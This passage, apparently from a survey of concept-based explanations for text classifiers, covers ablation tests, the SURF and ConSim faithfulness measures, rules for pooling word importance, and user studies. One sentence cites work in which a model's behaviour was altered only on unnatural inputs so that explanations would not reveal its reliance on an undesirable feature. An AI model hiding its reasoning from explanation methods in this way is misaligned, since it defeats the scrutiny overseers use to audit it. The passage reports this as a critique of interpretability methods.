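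$$z_k = s_k \sum_j \phi_{j,k}(c_j)$$

where $\phi_{j,k}$ is a learned function made of straight segments and $s_k$ is a scaling factor. For Sports, the curve of "athletic performance" rises and then flattens, so beyond some point more athletics adds nothing. A linear layer can't represent this, and the encoder may compensate by distorting the activation. Using curves lowered leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error of the concept activations, with almost no change in accuracy. The sum is still exact, but a reader now has to inspect a curve for every pair of a concept and a class. With 12 concepts and four classes, that means 48 curves instead of 48 numbers.

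Another approach accepts that the concepts are incomplete and reports what they miss. Steerling-8B, the model of Madsen and colleagues, generates text rather than classifying it, but its final layer is also linear. It splits each hidden state into a part from named concepts, a part from unnamed concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual. Every output logit is then the exact sum of three terms, $z_{\text{named}}$, $z_{\text{unnamed}}$ and $z_{\text{res}}$, and Madsen and colleagues report the concepts' share as

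$$\frac{|z_{\text{named}}| + |z_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|z_{\text{named}}| + |z_{\text{unnamed}}| + |z_{\text{res}}|}$$

This is more informative than leaving the residual out of the diagram, but the share counts unnamed concepts as explained. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the share is 87.5%, although the named concepts account for only half the total. Reporting the three terms separately would avoid this problem. The residual also doesn't prevent leakage into the named concepts. To limit this leakage, Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones in some training steps, especially early on.

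### Comparing two classes at a time

Since only differences between classes affect the probabilities, a diagram can show those instead of separate weights. For classes $a$ and $b$, the difference between the logits is

$$z_a - z_b = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_j c_j\,(W_{j,a} - W_{j,b})$$

In "coach manager", *sport roles* contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to the lead of Sports over Business and *finance* contributes 0.5 × −3 = −1.5, for a total of 3. Changing the units or adding 1 to every weight leaves these contributions the same, but replacing the two concepts with their sum and difference changes them to 0 and 3. The contributions also can't reveal leakage. A task with 20 classes has 190 pairs of classes, so a reader needs to choose the pairs that matter, such as those the classifier often confuses.

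*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies this idea to an image classifier, using non-negative matrix factorisation to extract ten concepts per class. It then uses integrated gradients to attribute the difference between two logits to the concepts. If the rest of the classifier is linear and the baseline is zero, this gives the products in the formula above. The method builds on earlier work that applied contrasts between two labels to text classifiers.

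One example compares beagles with English foxhounds, which the classifier often confuses. Some concepts raise both scores because they represent features that the breeds share, so their effects partly cancel when the two scores are compared. One concept from the beagle set even favours foxhound overall. A list of important beagle concepts would not show this. Similarly, in news classification, a concept such as "company names" could raise both the Business and Sci/Tech scores but do little to separate the two topics.

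Visser and colleagues then removed the top two concepts from the hidden states for 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the two classes' logits more than removing random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the other class, it also changed the difference more than removing concepts chosen by their ordinary importance. They trust the sign and ranking of the scores more than the exact sizes, because the factorisation only approximates the hidden states.

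## Testing whether the classifier uses the concepts

A table of weights isn't enough to show whether a trained classifier relies on a concept, because many different tables give the same predictions. Researchers therefore change the classifier's hidden state, run the remaining layers and see what happens to the output. Other tests check whether someone could predict the classifier's answers from the explanation.

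### Recovering the predictions from the concepts

The usual test of a whole set of concepts is recovery accuracy. The analyst rebuilds each hidden state from its concept activations, feeds the rebuilt state into the rest of the classifier, and counts how often the label stays the same. With $F$ for the part of the classifier above the cut, $h_i$ for the hidden state of text $i$ and $\hat h_i$ for the rebuilt one, the score over $n$ texts is

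$$\text{recovery accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max F(\hat h_i) = \arg\max F(h_i)\big]$$

Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, recovery accuracy compares the classifier's prediction from the rebuilt state with its original prediction. A text that the classifier gets wrong therefore counts as recovered only if the rebuilt state leads to the same mistake. Le Bail and colleagues treat recovery accuracy as a precondition for the other tests, and tuned every method they compared to keep it above 80%.

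A high score is easier to get than it sounds. The count ignores probabilities, so an article whose Sports probability drops from 99% to 51% still counts as recovered. If a classifier labels 90% of comments harmless, a reconstruction that always leads to "harmless" scores 90%. Close to the output, almost any sensible set of directions may be enough. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds statistically independent directions without using labels, yet 20 of its directions recovered 99.5% of BERT's labels on average over four datasets. Removing one of the 20 changed the label in only 2.5% of texts. The set is sufficient for the predictions, but that is little evidence about whether any single direction matters.

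### Removing one concept

To test a single concept, the analyst sets its activation to zero, rebuilds the hidden state without it, and compares the two outputs. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes. The total variation distance also registers changes that leave the label alone. With $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$ and $\hat h_{\setminus j}$ for the rebuilt state without concept $j$,

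$$\mathrm{TVD}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|\,p_k(\hat h) - p_k(\hat h_{\setminus j})\,\big|$$

If removing a concept lowers Sports from 95% to 60% and raises Business from 5% to 40%, the distance is 0.35 but the label doesn't flip. A drop in Sports from 51% to 49% flips the label, although the distance is only 0.02. The choice between the two measures may matter little, since Le Bail and colleagues found the same ranking of extraction methods with both.

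Both measures compare one rebuilt state with another, so they can't detect anything the reconstruction has already lost. For example, if the classifier relies on the name of a news agency and no concept captures that name, no ablation will reveal this reliance.

The choice of texts to average over matters much more. Suppose one concept is active in 1% of texts and removing it flips 90% of them, while another is active in 60% and removing it flips 5% of those. Over all texts, the flip rates are 0.9% and 3%, so the second concept looks more important. Over only the texts where each concept is active, the rates are 90% and 5%, so the first does. Le Bail and colleagues take this distinction from research on treatments, which separates the average effect on a whole population from the average effect on the people treated. They report the conditional rate, which covers only texts where the concept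 is active, to avoid penalising rare concepts.

Readers need the conditional rate to find the cause of a rare but serious error, and the overall rate to describe what drives most labels. If removing an inactive concept changes nothing, the overall rate is the conditional rate times the share of texts in which the concept is active, so readers can calculate it from a report that gives those two numbers.

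### Five methods on seven classifiers

Le Bail and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on text. They used five methods to extract 20 concepts each from seven language models, on AG News, IMDB film reviews and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They fine-tuned five of the models. For the other two, Mistral and Llama, they kept the weights fixed and learned a short sequence of vectors to put in front of each text. The table gives averages over the four datasets, first for BERT and then Llama 8B. Coherence is the standardised ConceptSim score, which measures the similarity between texts that activate the same concept.

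| Method | Labels recovered | Flip rate where active | Share of texts where active | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5%, 93.6% | 2.5%, 3.7% | 100%, 100% | 0.01, 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5%, 89.2% | 6.6%, 2.4% | 38%, 25% | 0.25, 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3%, 98.3% | 29.7%, 7.3% | 39%, 61% | 0.18, 0.10 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 97.4%, 88.9% | 2.0%, 16.0% | 20%, 42% | 0.31, 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7%, 96.4% | 9.9%, 17.6% | 10%, 10% | 0.45, 0.37 |

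HI-Concept has the highest flip rate on six of the seven models, and ClassifSAE has the highest on Llama. ClassifSAE's concepts are more coherent than HI-Concept's on all seven. In the paper's tables, ConceptSHAP's concepts are slightly more coherent than ClassifSAE's on Llama, and some other method scores higher than ClassifSAE on coherence in 6 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset. This contradicts the paper's claim that ClassifSAE has the highest coherence for every pair.

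The averages also hide large differences between datasets. HI-Concept's 29.7% on BERT combines 53.0% on AG News with 1.7% on offensive tweets.

On Llama, ClassifSAE's concepts have a stronger effect in the texts where they are active, but HI-Concept's have a stronger effect across all texts because they are active in six times as many. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average activation rate gives a rough overall effect of 4.5% per concept for HI-Concept and 1.8% for ClassifSAE.

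### Training for the test

HI-Concept's lead on the flip rate is to be expected, because its training rewards concepts for their effect on the output. Le Bail and colleagues point out that this reward is a stand-in for the flip rate. A method trained on something close to the test will usually do well on it, whether or not it has found the concepts the classifier uses.

The results on T5 suggested that the network HI-Concept trains to rebuild the hidden states comes to depend on every activation being present. The same may have happened on AG News with DeBERTa, another Transformer, where removing a single HI-Concept concept flipped the label in 81% of the texts in which it was active. If every damaged hidden state got the same label, 75% of the labels would flip, assuming four equally common topics.

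ClassifSAE has a similar advantage on coherence. To compute ConceptSim, Le Bail and colleagues separate active texts from inactive ones by splitting each concept's activations into the two groups with the least internal variance. They average the embedding similarity over all pairs of active texts. They then average over concepts, weighting each by its number of pairs so that a concept active in three near-identical texts can't raise the score much. Standardising with each dataset's mean and variance gives random pairs of texts a score of about zero.

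A concept active in many texts can hardly score well on this measure. Suppose two AG News articles on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.15, and two on different topics 0.03. A concept active in all articles on one topic then scores 0.15. One active in all articles on two topics scores 0.09, because half of its pairs combine articles on different topics. On AG News with GPT-J, HI-Concept's concepts were active in 51% of articles and had an unstandardised score of 0.08, while ClassifSAE's were active in 8% and scored 0.16. ClassifSAE penalises widely active concepts, so its training partly optimises for coherence. When Le Bail and colleagues switched its components on and off for one model, the penalty alone gave the highest ConceptSim, and the jointly trained classifier mainly increased the effect of ablation.

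This makes the flip rates the more persuasive part of ClassifSAE's results. ClassifSAE is trained without running the layers above the cut, so it cannot directly optimise for how those layers respond when a concept is removed. ConceptSim is also uninformative on some data. On the film reviews, every method scored between 0.29 and 0.32 before standardisation, including ICA, whose directions are active everywhere.

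### Targeted and random ablation

A classifier with a built-in concept layer can't predict without its concepts, so Ranjbar and colleagues test Gated Concept Adapters more narrowly, by checking whether the units with the largest computed contributions are the ones that matter to the prediction. They rank the units by layer weight times activation times class weight, which is each unit's term in the sum for the logit. They set the highest-ranking units to zero (ten in the emotion test), then recompute the layer weights and the prediction. As a control, they remove the same number of units at random. The table shows the average drop in the label's probability, in percentage points.

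| Classifier | Most supportive units removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, trained with the concept terms | 28.3 | 0.1 |
| Emotions, trained without them | 37.1 | 0.3 |
| Emotions, encoder fine-tuned first and then frozen | 46.7 | 0.3 |
| AG News, trained with the concept terms | 39.6 | 0.1 |
| AG News, trained without them | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Toxic comments, main label | 34.7 | 0.3 |

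In one AG News article about the swimmer Michael Phelps winning gold, the probability of Sports fell from 95% to 16%. The effect grows as more units are removed. For emotions, removing five units lowers the probability by 20 points, and removing twenty lowers it by 35.

Random removal is a weak control, even though the contrast with it looks dramatic. The emotion classifier has 672 units, and a random draw of ten misses all ten of the most supportive ones about 86% of the time. For given layer weights, the logit is also a sum of the terms that determine the ranking, so deleting the largest positive terms has to lower the logit. A classifier with 672 meaningless units would show the same pattern. A stricter control would remove units that are just as active but have small class weights.

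Ranjbar and colleagues caution that a large gap shows reliance inside the learned interface, but does not prove that each unit is a clean concept or that human-readable concepts account for the whole prediction. Their emotion results support this. The version trained without the six concept terms has more redundant units, yet removing its top ten has a larger effect. The largest effect, 48.8 points, came from a version with no concept terms and a single narrow concept layer that all the evidence has to pass through.

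They also used the concepts to make the toxicity classifier less sensitive to which identity group a comment mentions. They froze the trained classifier and learned only a multiplier for each concept and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant. The average change in the logit when one identity term replaced another fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while the F1 score for toxicity fell by about 0.01. So the units carry information about identity that affects the label, and an analyst can partly reduce its effect without retraining the encoder. The experiment doesn't test the concepts' names, because the multipliers came from training rather than from anyone reading those names.

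### Hidden states that no text produces

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object to ablation altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They study image classifiers, but both of their reasons also apply to text.

One problem with deleting a concept is that nobody knows how to delete exactly one. A value of zero may not mean the concept is absent, and if the directions of *sport roles* and *match scores* overlap, subtracting the first also removes part of the second. Another problem is that no real input might produce the altered hidden state. For example, there may be no possible article that corresponds to a match report with every trace of players and coaches removed and everything else intact. The classifier's remaining layers never saw such a state in training, and a non-linear network can respond to it unpredictably. If the label flips, the cause may therefore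 be the unnatural state, and the concept was not necessarily evidence for the class. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on attribution in which researchers exploited this problem by changing a model's behavior only on unnatural inputs, which hid its reliance on an undesirable feature from the explanation.

The objection is serious, but more so for some methods than others. A typical ClassifSAE concept is inactive in 90% of texts, so zero is its normal value. ICA activations are practically never zero, so setting one to zero is much less natural. If only a linear layer follows the cut, the output changes by exactly the concept's contribution, however unnatural the state. The problem is worst when a concept is nearly always active and several non-linear layers follow the cut. An analyst can reduce the problem by replacing the activation with values from other texts and averaging the results, but doing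 this properly requires knowing which combinations of activations are realistic.

### Concepts that stand in for one another

Ablating concepts one at a time can also miss concepts that the classifier does use. Suppose *sport roles* and *match scores* each add 3 to the lead of Sports over Business in a match report, and everything else subtracts 1, so the lead is 5. Removing either concept leaves a lead of 2, so the label stays the same, and both concepts have a flip rate of zero in such texts. Removing both reduces the lead to −1, and the label flips.

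The AG News classifier trained without concept terms probably shows this on a larger scale. Removing its top units lowered the probability by only 5 points, but the classifier can't be ignoring them, because every prediction it makes passes through them. Its units are more strongly correlated than those of the version trained with the terms, so when some are removed, the others still carry much the same evidence.

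The remedy is to remove concepts in groups. Using Pythia with 1 billion parameters on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and finally all of the concepts assigned to one class, and measured the change in accuracy after each removal. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as more concepts were removed. With the plain sparse autoencoder, accuracy fell only a little at first, and the drop reached that of ClassifSAE only when the whole group was gone, as one would expect if its concepts were redundant. Removing concepts one at a time would have made the plain autoencoder's concepts look less important than they are as a group.

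Removing concepts as a group has its own drawback, because a hidden state without any Sports concepts is even less like that of a real text. Testing every combination is also impractical, since 20 concepts have more than a million subsets. The Shapley values in ConceptSHAP average over such subsets, but they measure only how much accuracy each concept recovers.

### Rebuilding the outputs from the explanation

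None of the tests so far uses the importance scores that a reader sees in the diagram. Recovery accuracy depends only on the concept activations, so it would be the same if someone shuffled all the numbers on the lines to the classes. Kumar and Ahuja designed SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) to include them. It multiplies each concept's activation $c_j$ by its stated importance $\alpha_{j,k}$ for class $k$ and adds up the results:

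$$\hat z_k = b_k + \sum_j \alpha_{j,k}\,c_j$$

A reader with a diagram couldn't be expected to do much more arithmetic than this. SURF then compares these logits with the classifier's own using two error measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the logits over all classes. The second is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, the same formula as the total variation distance.

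To check the test itself, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect one consisted of the classifier's own final weights, split into a direction and a length for each class. They then replaced the lengths with random importances, and after that replaced the directions with random ones too. For comparison, they also ran a reconstruction test of the same kind as recovery accuracy, and ConceptSHAP's test, which trains an extra two-layer network to rebuild the hidden state.

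| Explanation | Labels matched, reconstruction | Labels matched, extra network | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9% | 0.00 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3% | 98% | 0.88 |

Random importances got a perfect score on the reconstruction test. The extra network did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones, so its score can't measure the quality of the explanation.

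Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods, with five concepts for each of 101 classes of photographs, and concluded that none of them was faithful. The methods looked much better when judged only by how often they matched the classifier's label. One method based on non-negative matrix factorisation matched it for 98.9% of images, but had a probability error of 0.63. The sparse autoencoder did best, matching the label for 99.2% of images with a probability error of 0.20. Adding more concepts helped some methods but hardly helped others.

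The verdict depends on reading importances as multipliers, and not every method defines them that way. CRAFT, one of the seven, uses Sobol indices, as COCKATIEL does for text, and ConceptSHAP uses shares of recovered accuracy. Multiplying either by activations shouldn't be expected to give the logits, so a bad SURF score for such a method may mean only that its importances shouldn't be multiplied. The warning is still useful, because readers can easily take a number on a line from a concept to a class as a multiplier.

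SURF also works only for concepts taken just before a linear final layer, which excludes cuts deeper in the network, like the one Le Bail and colleagues made in Llama. Its score doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so a concept bottleneck with a linear final layer gets a perfect score by construction, even if those names are random strings.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Poché and colleagues test the explanation as a whole, including the concept names. In *ConSim*, they give it to a language model, the simulator, and measure how often the simulator correctly predicts the classifier's answers. The simulator first gets a description of the task, the important concepts of each class, and a few words for each concept. It may also see 20 texts with the classifier's answers. It then has to predict the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, without any explanation of those texts, since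 that could reveal the answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that labelled every text correctly would match only about half of the classifier's answers.

One of their prompts explains a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies. Concept 7 has the words "photography", "photographer" and "portraits" and counts towards photographer. Two concepts count towards dentist. The first concept's words include "dentistry" and "teeth", and the second's are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". This suggests that the classifier may lean towards dentist when a biography contains Indian names or places, which a reader couldn't learn from the class names.

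When the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, seemingly because the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts. Poché and colleagues therefore also ran the test with names like "Class_0", and the explanations clearly helped. Explaining individual texts in the learning phase added nothing once the simulator had the global explanation.

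They ran more than 20,000 such experiments on four datasets and five classifiers, and ranked the extraction methods by how often each beat the others. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, though it could run only on the two classifiers they had retrained to have non-negative hidden states. Sparse autoencoders and ICA shared second place. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, a closely related method, did worse than no explanation. Singular value decomposition looks good on several measures of how well concepts preserve the classifier's information, so preserving information is evidently not enough to help a reader. Across all methods, simulators did better with more faithful concepts and simpler explanations.

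Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way. A language model can keep track of hundreds of words about 20 concepts, which a person may not be able to do.

ConSim also shares a weakness with the naive Bayes consistency test for attention, which is that neither changes the texts. A simulator could use Indian place names to predict "dentist" correctly even if the classifier ignores them. To find out whether the classifier uses the place names, someone would have to replace them in the biographies and run the classifier again.

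## What a summary of a whole dataset leaves out

A diagram of a whole dataset can be misleading even when the links for every text are correct, because words and concepts have different effects in different texts. A dataset-wide table gives only one number per link, and the rule for choosing that number can by itself change which words rank highest.

### How the pooling rule ranks words

Many global word lists start from local explanations. LIME, for example, scores each word in a text for its effect on that one prediction, and the analyst then has to merge a word's scores from thousands of texts. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared three ways to do this. With $a_{i,w}$ for the score of word $w$ in text $i$, and $n_w$ for the number of texts in which that score isn't zero, they are

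$$S_w = \sqrt{\sum_i |a_{i,w}|}, \qquad A_w = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_i |a_{i,w}|, \qquad E_w = \left(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) S_w$$

The square-root score $S_w$ comes from LIME. It ranks words exactly as the plain sum would, because taking the root doesn't change their order. The score $A_w$ is the average. The class-entropy score $E_w$ multiplies $S_w$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $H_w$, the entropy of the word's importance across classes. This entropy is highest for a word that matters equally for every class and zero for a word that matters for only one.

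Suppose one word occurs in 1,000 texts and scores 0.05 each time, while another occurs in ten texts and scores 0.6 each time. The common word ranks higher by sum (50 against 6) and by square root of the sum (7.1 against 2.4), but the rare word ranks higher by average (0.6 against 0.05). Both rankings are legitimate, for the same reason that overall and conditional ablation effects can rank concepts differently. If the common word matters equally for all classes and the rare one matters only for Sports, the class-entropy score is 0 for the common word and 2.4 for the rare one.

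All three rules use absolute values, so a word can rank near the top even if it raises a class's score in half of the texts that contain it and lowers the score in the other half. The list won't show that the word's effect changes direction.

To compare the rules, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from every test text in order of their global rank under each rule and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The square-root rule did barely better than random deletion because it ranks common words and punctuation highly. The average did best for a sentiment classifier. The class-entropy score did best on 20 Newsgroups, where a word may be decisive for one topic but irrelevant to the other 19, which lowers its average.

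*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* found instead that the average did worst. Its local method, Anchors, marks a word as decisive if the prediction usually stays the same when the rest of the text is changed at random. A word that occurs only once and happens to be decisive there gets the highest possible average. For spam reviews of home products, the ten words with the highest averages included "castle", "kumar" and "farewell". The square-root list included "great" and "love", but also "and", "my" and "I".

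The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text. The Anchors study removed only each class's top 20 words, wherever they occurred, so a list of rare words left most texts unchanged and scored badly.

The Anchors study also proposes a rule that corrects for noise. In its experiments, the rule doubles a word's share of all decisive occurrences and subtracts its share of the other occurrences. If "the" accounts for 3% of the decisive occurrences and 5% of the other occurrences, it scores 6 − 5 = 1. If "broke" accounts for 2% and 0.1%, it scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9. The rule did about as well as the square root on the deletion test, and its lists contained fewer function words.

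The choice of rule matters outside text too. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest average importance, at 0.73, but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average importance, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

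### Negation, irony and word sense

A table that gives each word one number regardless of its neighbours leaves out context, and no pooling rule can fix that. Shi and colleagues' list of 20 words for negative beauty reviews includes both "not" and "disappointing". A reader who adds up the evidence from each word would conclude that "not disappointing" is a worse verdict than "disappointing".

Choosing better numbers doesn't help. Let $d$, $g$ and $n$ be the amounts by which "disappointing", "good" and "not" raise the lead of Negative over Positive, and let $b$ be a constant. To label the one-word reviews "disappointing" and "good" correctly, a table needs

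$$d + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g + b < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d > g$$

To label "not disappointing" and "not good" correctly, it needs

$$n + d + b < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad n + g + b > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad g > d$$

No numbers satisfy both conditions. Adding concepts between the words and the classes does not change this if the links are fixed, because multiplying the word-to-concept table by the concept-to-class table still gives each word a single number per class.

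A Transformer can classify all four reviews correctly because the hidden state at "disappointing" also depends on the "not" before it. A concept such as "complaint" might have an activation of 1 at 95% of the word's occurrences and 0 at the 5% that follow a "not", so the average link between the word and the concept is 0.95. That average describes the word well over the whole dataset, but it is wrong for every review that says "not disappointing". Irony causes the same problem. "Great" is the top word for positive beauty reviews, and an average link would also count it in favour of the product in "Great, it leaked all over my bag."

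Word lists also don't show which sense of a word matters. In the Anchors study, "hand" ranked first for positive tweets about the coronavirus, but the list didn't show that people were writing about hand sanitizer. The word did affect the classifier in that phrase. Adding "I bought hand sanitizers" to every tweet with a different label cut the classifier's accuracy by 44%, while adding "I bought sanitizers" cut it by 2%. But nobody tested "hand" in other phrases, so the experiment doesn't show that the word has this effect in general.

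One remedy is to give phrases their own rows, but the table then grows quickly. The 39,837 terms of AG News can form about 1.6 billion two-word sequences, though most never occur. The Anchors study covered only single words to avoid this growth.

### A separate rule for each text

Fixed weights between concepts and classes have a similar limitation. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* gives the example of a patient who writes that a drug works but has a side effect, and adds that most other medications cause it too. In a concept bottleneck with fixed weights, "side effects" always counts heavily against the drug, so the model calls the review negative even though the patient is satisfied.

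The paper's own model, LICEM, computes new weights for every text. It represents each concept by a vector that depends on the text. One small network turns this vector into the concept's weights, and another computes the constants from all the vectors together:

$$z_k(x) = b_k(x) + \sum_j c_j(x)\,W_{j,k}(x)$$

Suppose both concepts have an activation of 1. With fixed weights of 1 for "effective" and −1.5 for "side effects", the positive class scores −0.5. LICEM might instead assign weights of 2 and −0.2 for this review, which give a score of 1.8. The contributions still add up exactly to the score, so a reader can see that "side effects" contributed little.

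The table compares the test accuracy of the two approaches. Both get their concepts from the language model Mixtral, which outputs yes or no for each concept in each text. The last column shows the accuracy of a small network that uses Mixtral's hidden states directly.

| Dataset | Classes | Fixed weights | LICEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 82.7% | 89.6% | 88.8% |
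| Drug reviews | 2 | 47.4% | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| IMDB | 2 | 85.0% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Question types | 50 | 45.7% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Banking queries | 77 | 7.9% | 89.3% | 91.8% |

LICEM roughly matches the unconstrained network on most of these datasets. The drug result probably exaggerates LICEM's advantage over fixed weights. With two classes, always guessing the more common one would be right at least half the time, so the fixed-weight model seems to have trained badly.

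For the banking dataset, the model has only four concepts: a transaction, a problem, an account and a request for help. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 combinations, so a fixed table from concepts to classes could predict at most 16 of the 77 classes. LICEM gets 89.3% right, so most of the information that separates the classes must come from the weights and constants, which a neural network computes from vectors that people can't read. An explanation might show that "account" contributed strongly to one class, but not what in the query made its weight so large.

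LICEM's predictions do depend on the concepts. On three datasets with human concept labels, changing a concept's value affected LICEM's predictions more than those of the fixed-weight model. But other information could still enter through the weights.

LICEM also has no single table of weights for a whole dataset. An analyst can average its weights over the dataset, but this brings back the pooling problem. According to the paper, even the explanation of one text may overwhelm readers when there are many concepts or classes.

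*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) offers a compromise between one rule per text and one rule for the whole dataset. It fits a simple local model to each example and penalizes differences between the models of similar examples. With no penalty, each example keeps its own LIME-style explanation. As the penalty grows, the explanations merge into clusters and finally into a single one. In the drug example, an analyst could stop at the level where reviews that excuse the side effects form their own group.

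### Concepts that change each other's effects

A classifier with a non-linear final layer may have no single weight for a concept even in principle. Suppose the score for a positive drug review is

$$z = 2e - 1.5s + 1.3\,es$$

where $e$ and $s$ are 1 if the review mentions effectiveness and side effects, and 0 otherwise. Side effects lower the score by 1.5 when the drug doesn't work and by only 0.2 when it does. If 70% of the reviews call the drug effective, the average effect is −0.59. If only 20% do, it is −1.24. The classifier is the same in both cases, but a summary would give "side effects" twice as much weight in the second dataset.

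Moreau and colleagues replace weights with curves, but this doesn't solve the problem. The score is still a sum of one curve per concept, so the curve for side effects can't depend on effectiveness.

The experiments with LICEM give a rough idea of how much such interactions matter. One comparison model puts a decision tree on top of Mixtral's yes-or-no answers. A tree can combine concepts in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and for the drug reviews, which have only two concepts, it can represent any rule. The tree reached 84.0% on restaurant reviews, 53.3% on drug reviews and 86.1% on IMDB, which closes between a fifth and a third of the gap between fixed weights and LICEM. The rest of LICEM's advantage probably comes from details missing from the answers, such as how bad the side effects were.

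### The same classifier on other texts

A summary describes how a classifier behaves on the texts used to produce the summary. When Shi and colleagues applied a network trained on IMDB film reviews to reviews of beauty products, it classified 71% of them correctly, compared with about 93% for networks trained on beauty reviews. They attribute the 71% to words that matter in both domains, such as "disappointed" and "loved". That is plausible, but they don't report testing it by deleting the shared words.

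The film list for this network also contains "boring", "dull" and the digits from ratings out of ten, which are of little use for judging face cream. A list computed on beauty reviews would look quite different, even though the network's parameters haven't changed. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing such lists between two sets of texts, which requires only the predicted labels. When they split one dataset at random, the word scores were similar in every part, so a large difference on new texts would be a useful warning that the old summary no longer applies. A list can also reflect the source of the articles more than the class itself, as when "boston" turned up as a business word.

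Summaries can also change when the analyst repeats the procedure. The faster versions of the Anchors computation differed from the full version in about four of the top 20 words, usually with little loss on the deletion test. A word's presence near the bottom of such a list therefore doesn't mean much.

There is less evidence about concepts. Shi and colleagues doubled the number of concepts in their BERT network from 10 to 20, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points on the three datasets. They didn't check whether the original 10 concepts remained, so the occupations, for example, may have split into several units or merged with something else. The similar accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts stayed the same, since very different tables can give the same predictions.

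The accuracy of the fixed-weight bottleneck in the LICEM paper varied widely between runs. When it learned from human concept labels, its accuracy over three runs averaged 71.4% on restaurant reviews, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and 34.6% on drug reviews, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. LICEM's accuracy varied by less than a point. The bottleneck's runs differed so much that they can't all have learned the same links. A simple safeguard would be to repeat the training or extraction and report only the links that recur.

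### Whether summaries help people

A summary may leave out a lot and still be useful. The evidence from users is mixed and depends on what they have to do with the explanation.

Predicting a text classifier's output is hard even with explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five kinds of explanation and found that none clearly helped people predict the classifier's answers to both new texts and altered ones. People's ratings of an explanation's quality also didn't predict how much it helped them with altered inputs.

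*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added a more practical task. Participants guessed whether a BERT classifier had judged a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. They saw explanations during practice but not during the test. People are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, compared with 89.8% for the classifier, so participants couldn't rely on their own judgement to guess its answer.

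No explanation clearly improved people's guesses of the label. In the editing task, LIME and integrated gradients didn't help people manipulate BERT's predictions, but a global word list did. It showed the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. Such a list can't capture negation or any other effect of context, yet it was more useful for editing than explanations of individual texts. This is probably because editing requires knowing only a few words that reliably change the prediction, while guessing the label requires knowing how all the words combine.

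Global and local concept explanations may work better together. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted whether an image classifier would label an image as a zebra. Those who saw both kinds of explanation were right 82% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the global kind.

Other encouraging results provide little evidence about global summaries. Sun and colleagues asked people to guess a classifier's labels using explanations that showed how much each concept contributed to the comparison between classes, which can give away the answer. In the LICEM study, nearly 80% of the expert participants found its explanations more plausible than those of a rule-based model, but this does not show that the explanations were faithful.

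Tests with language models in place of people now look less reliable too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments. When the simulator was given the real class names, explanations again made little difference. For one group of occupations, one extraction method described "dentist" by words like "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class, while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both methods.

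ConSim tried to prevent such shortcuts by hiding the class names, and explanations then seemed to help. Poché and colleagues tested this by giving the simulator a fake explanation that uses the class names themselves as concepts, pairing "Class_0" with "surgeon", for example. The fake explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method. Explanations can therefore score well merely by revealing what the hidden labels mean, which casts doubt on the earlier ranking of extraction methods.

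A good summary may make developers less confident. All ten developers in a preliminary study by Okeson and colleagues used feature rankings by average importance in their work. Seven of them then saw the usual ranking for a model, followed by three others based on different statistics. Most first described the model by a few top features, then began to doubt these descriptions when the rankings disagreed. One participant traced the high rank of capital gains to a few extreme values. Another found blood pressure readings too low to be real. Participants also worried that comparing several rankings would take more time than they usually have.
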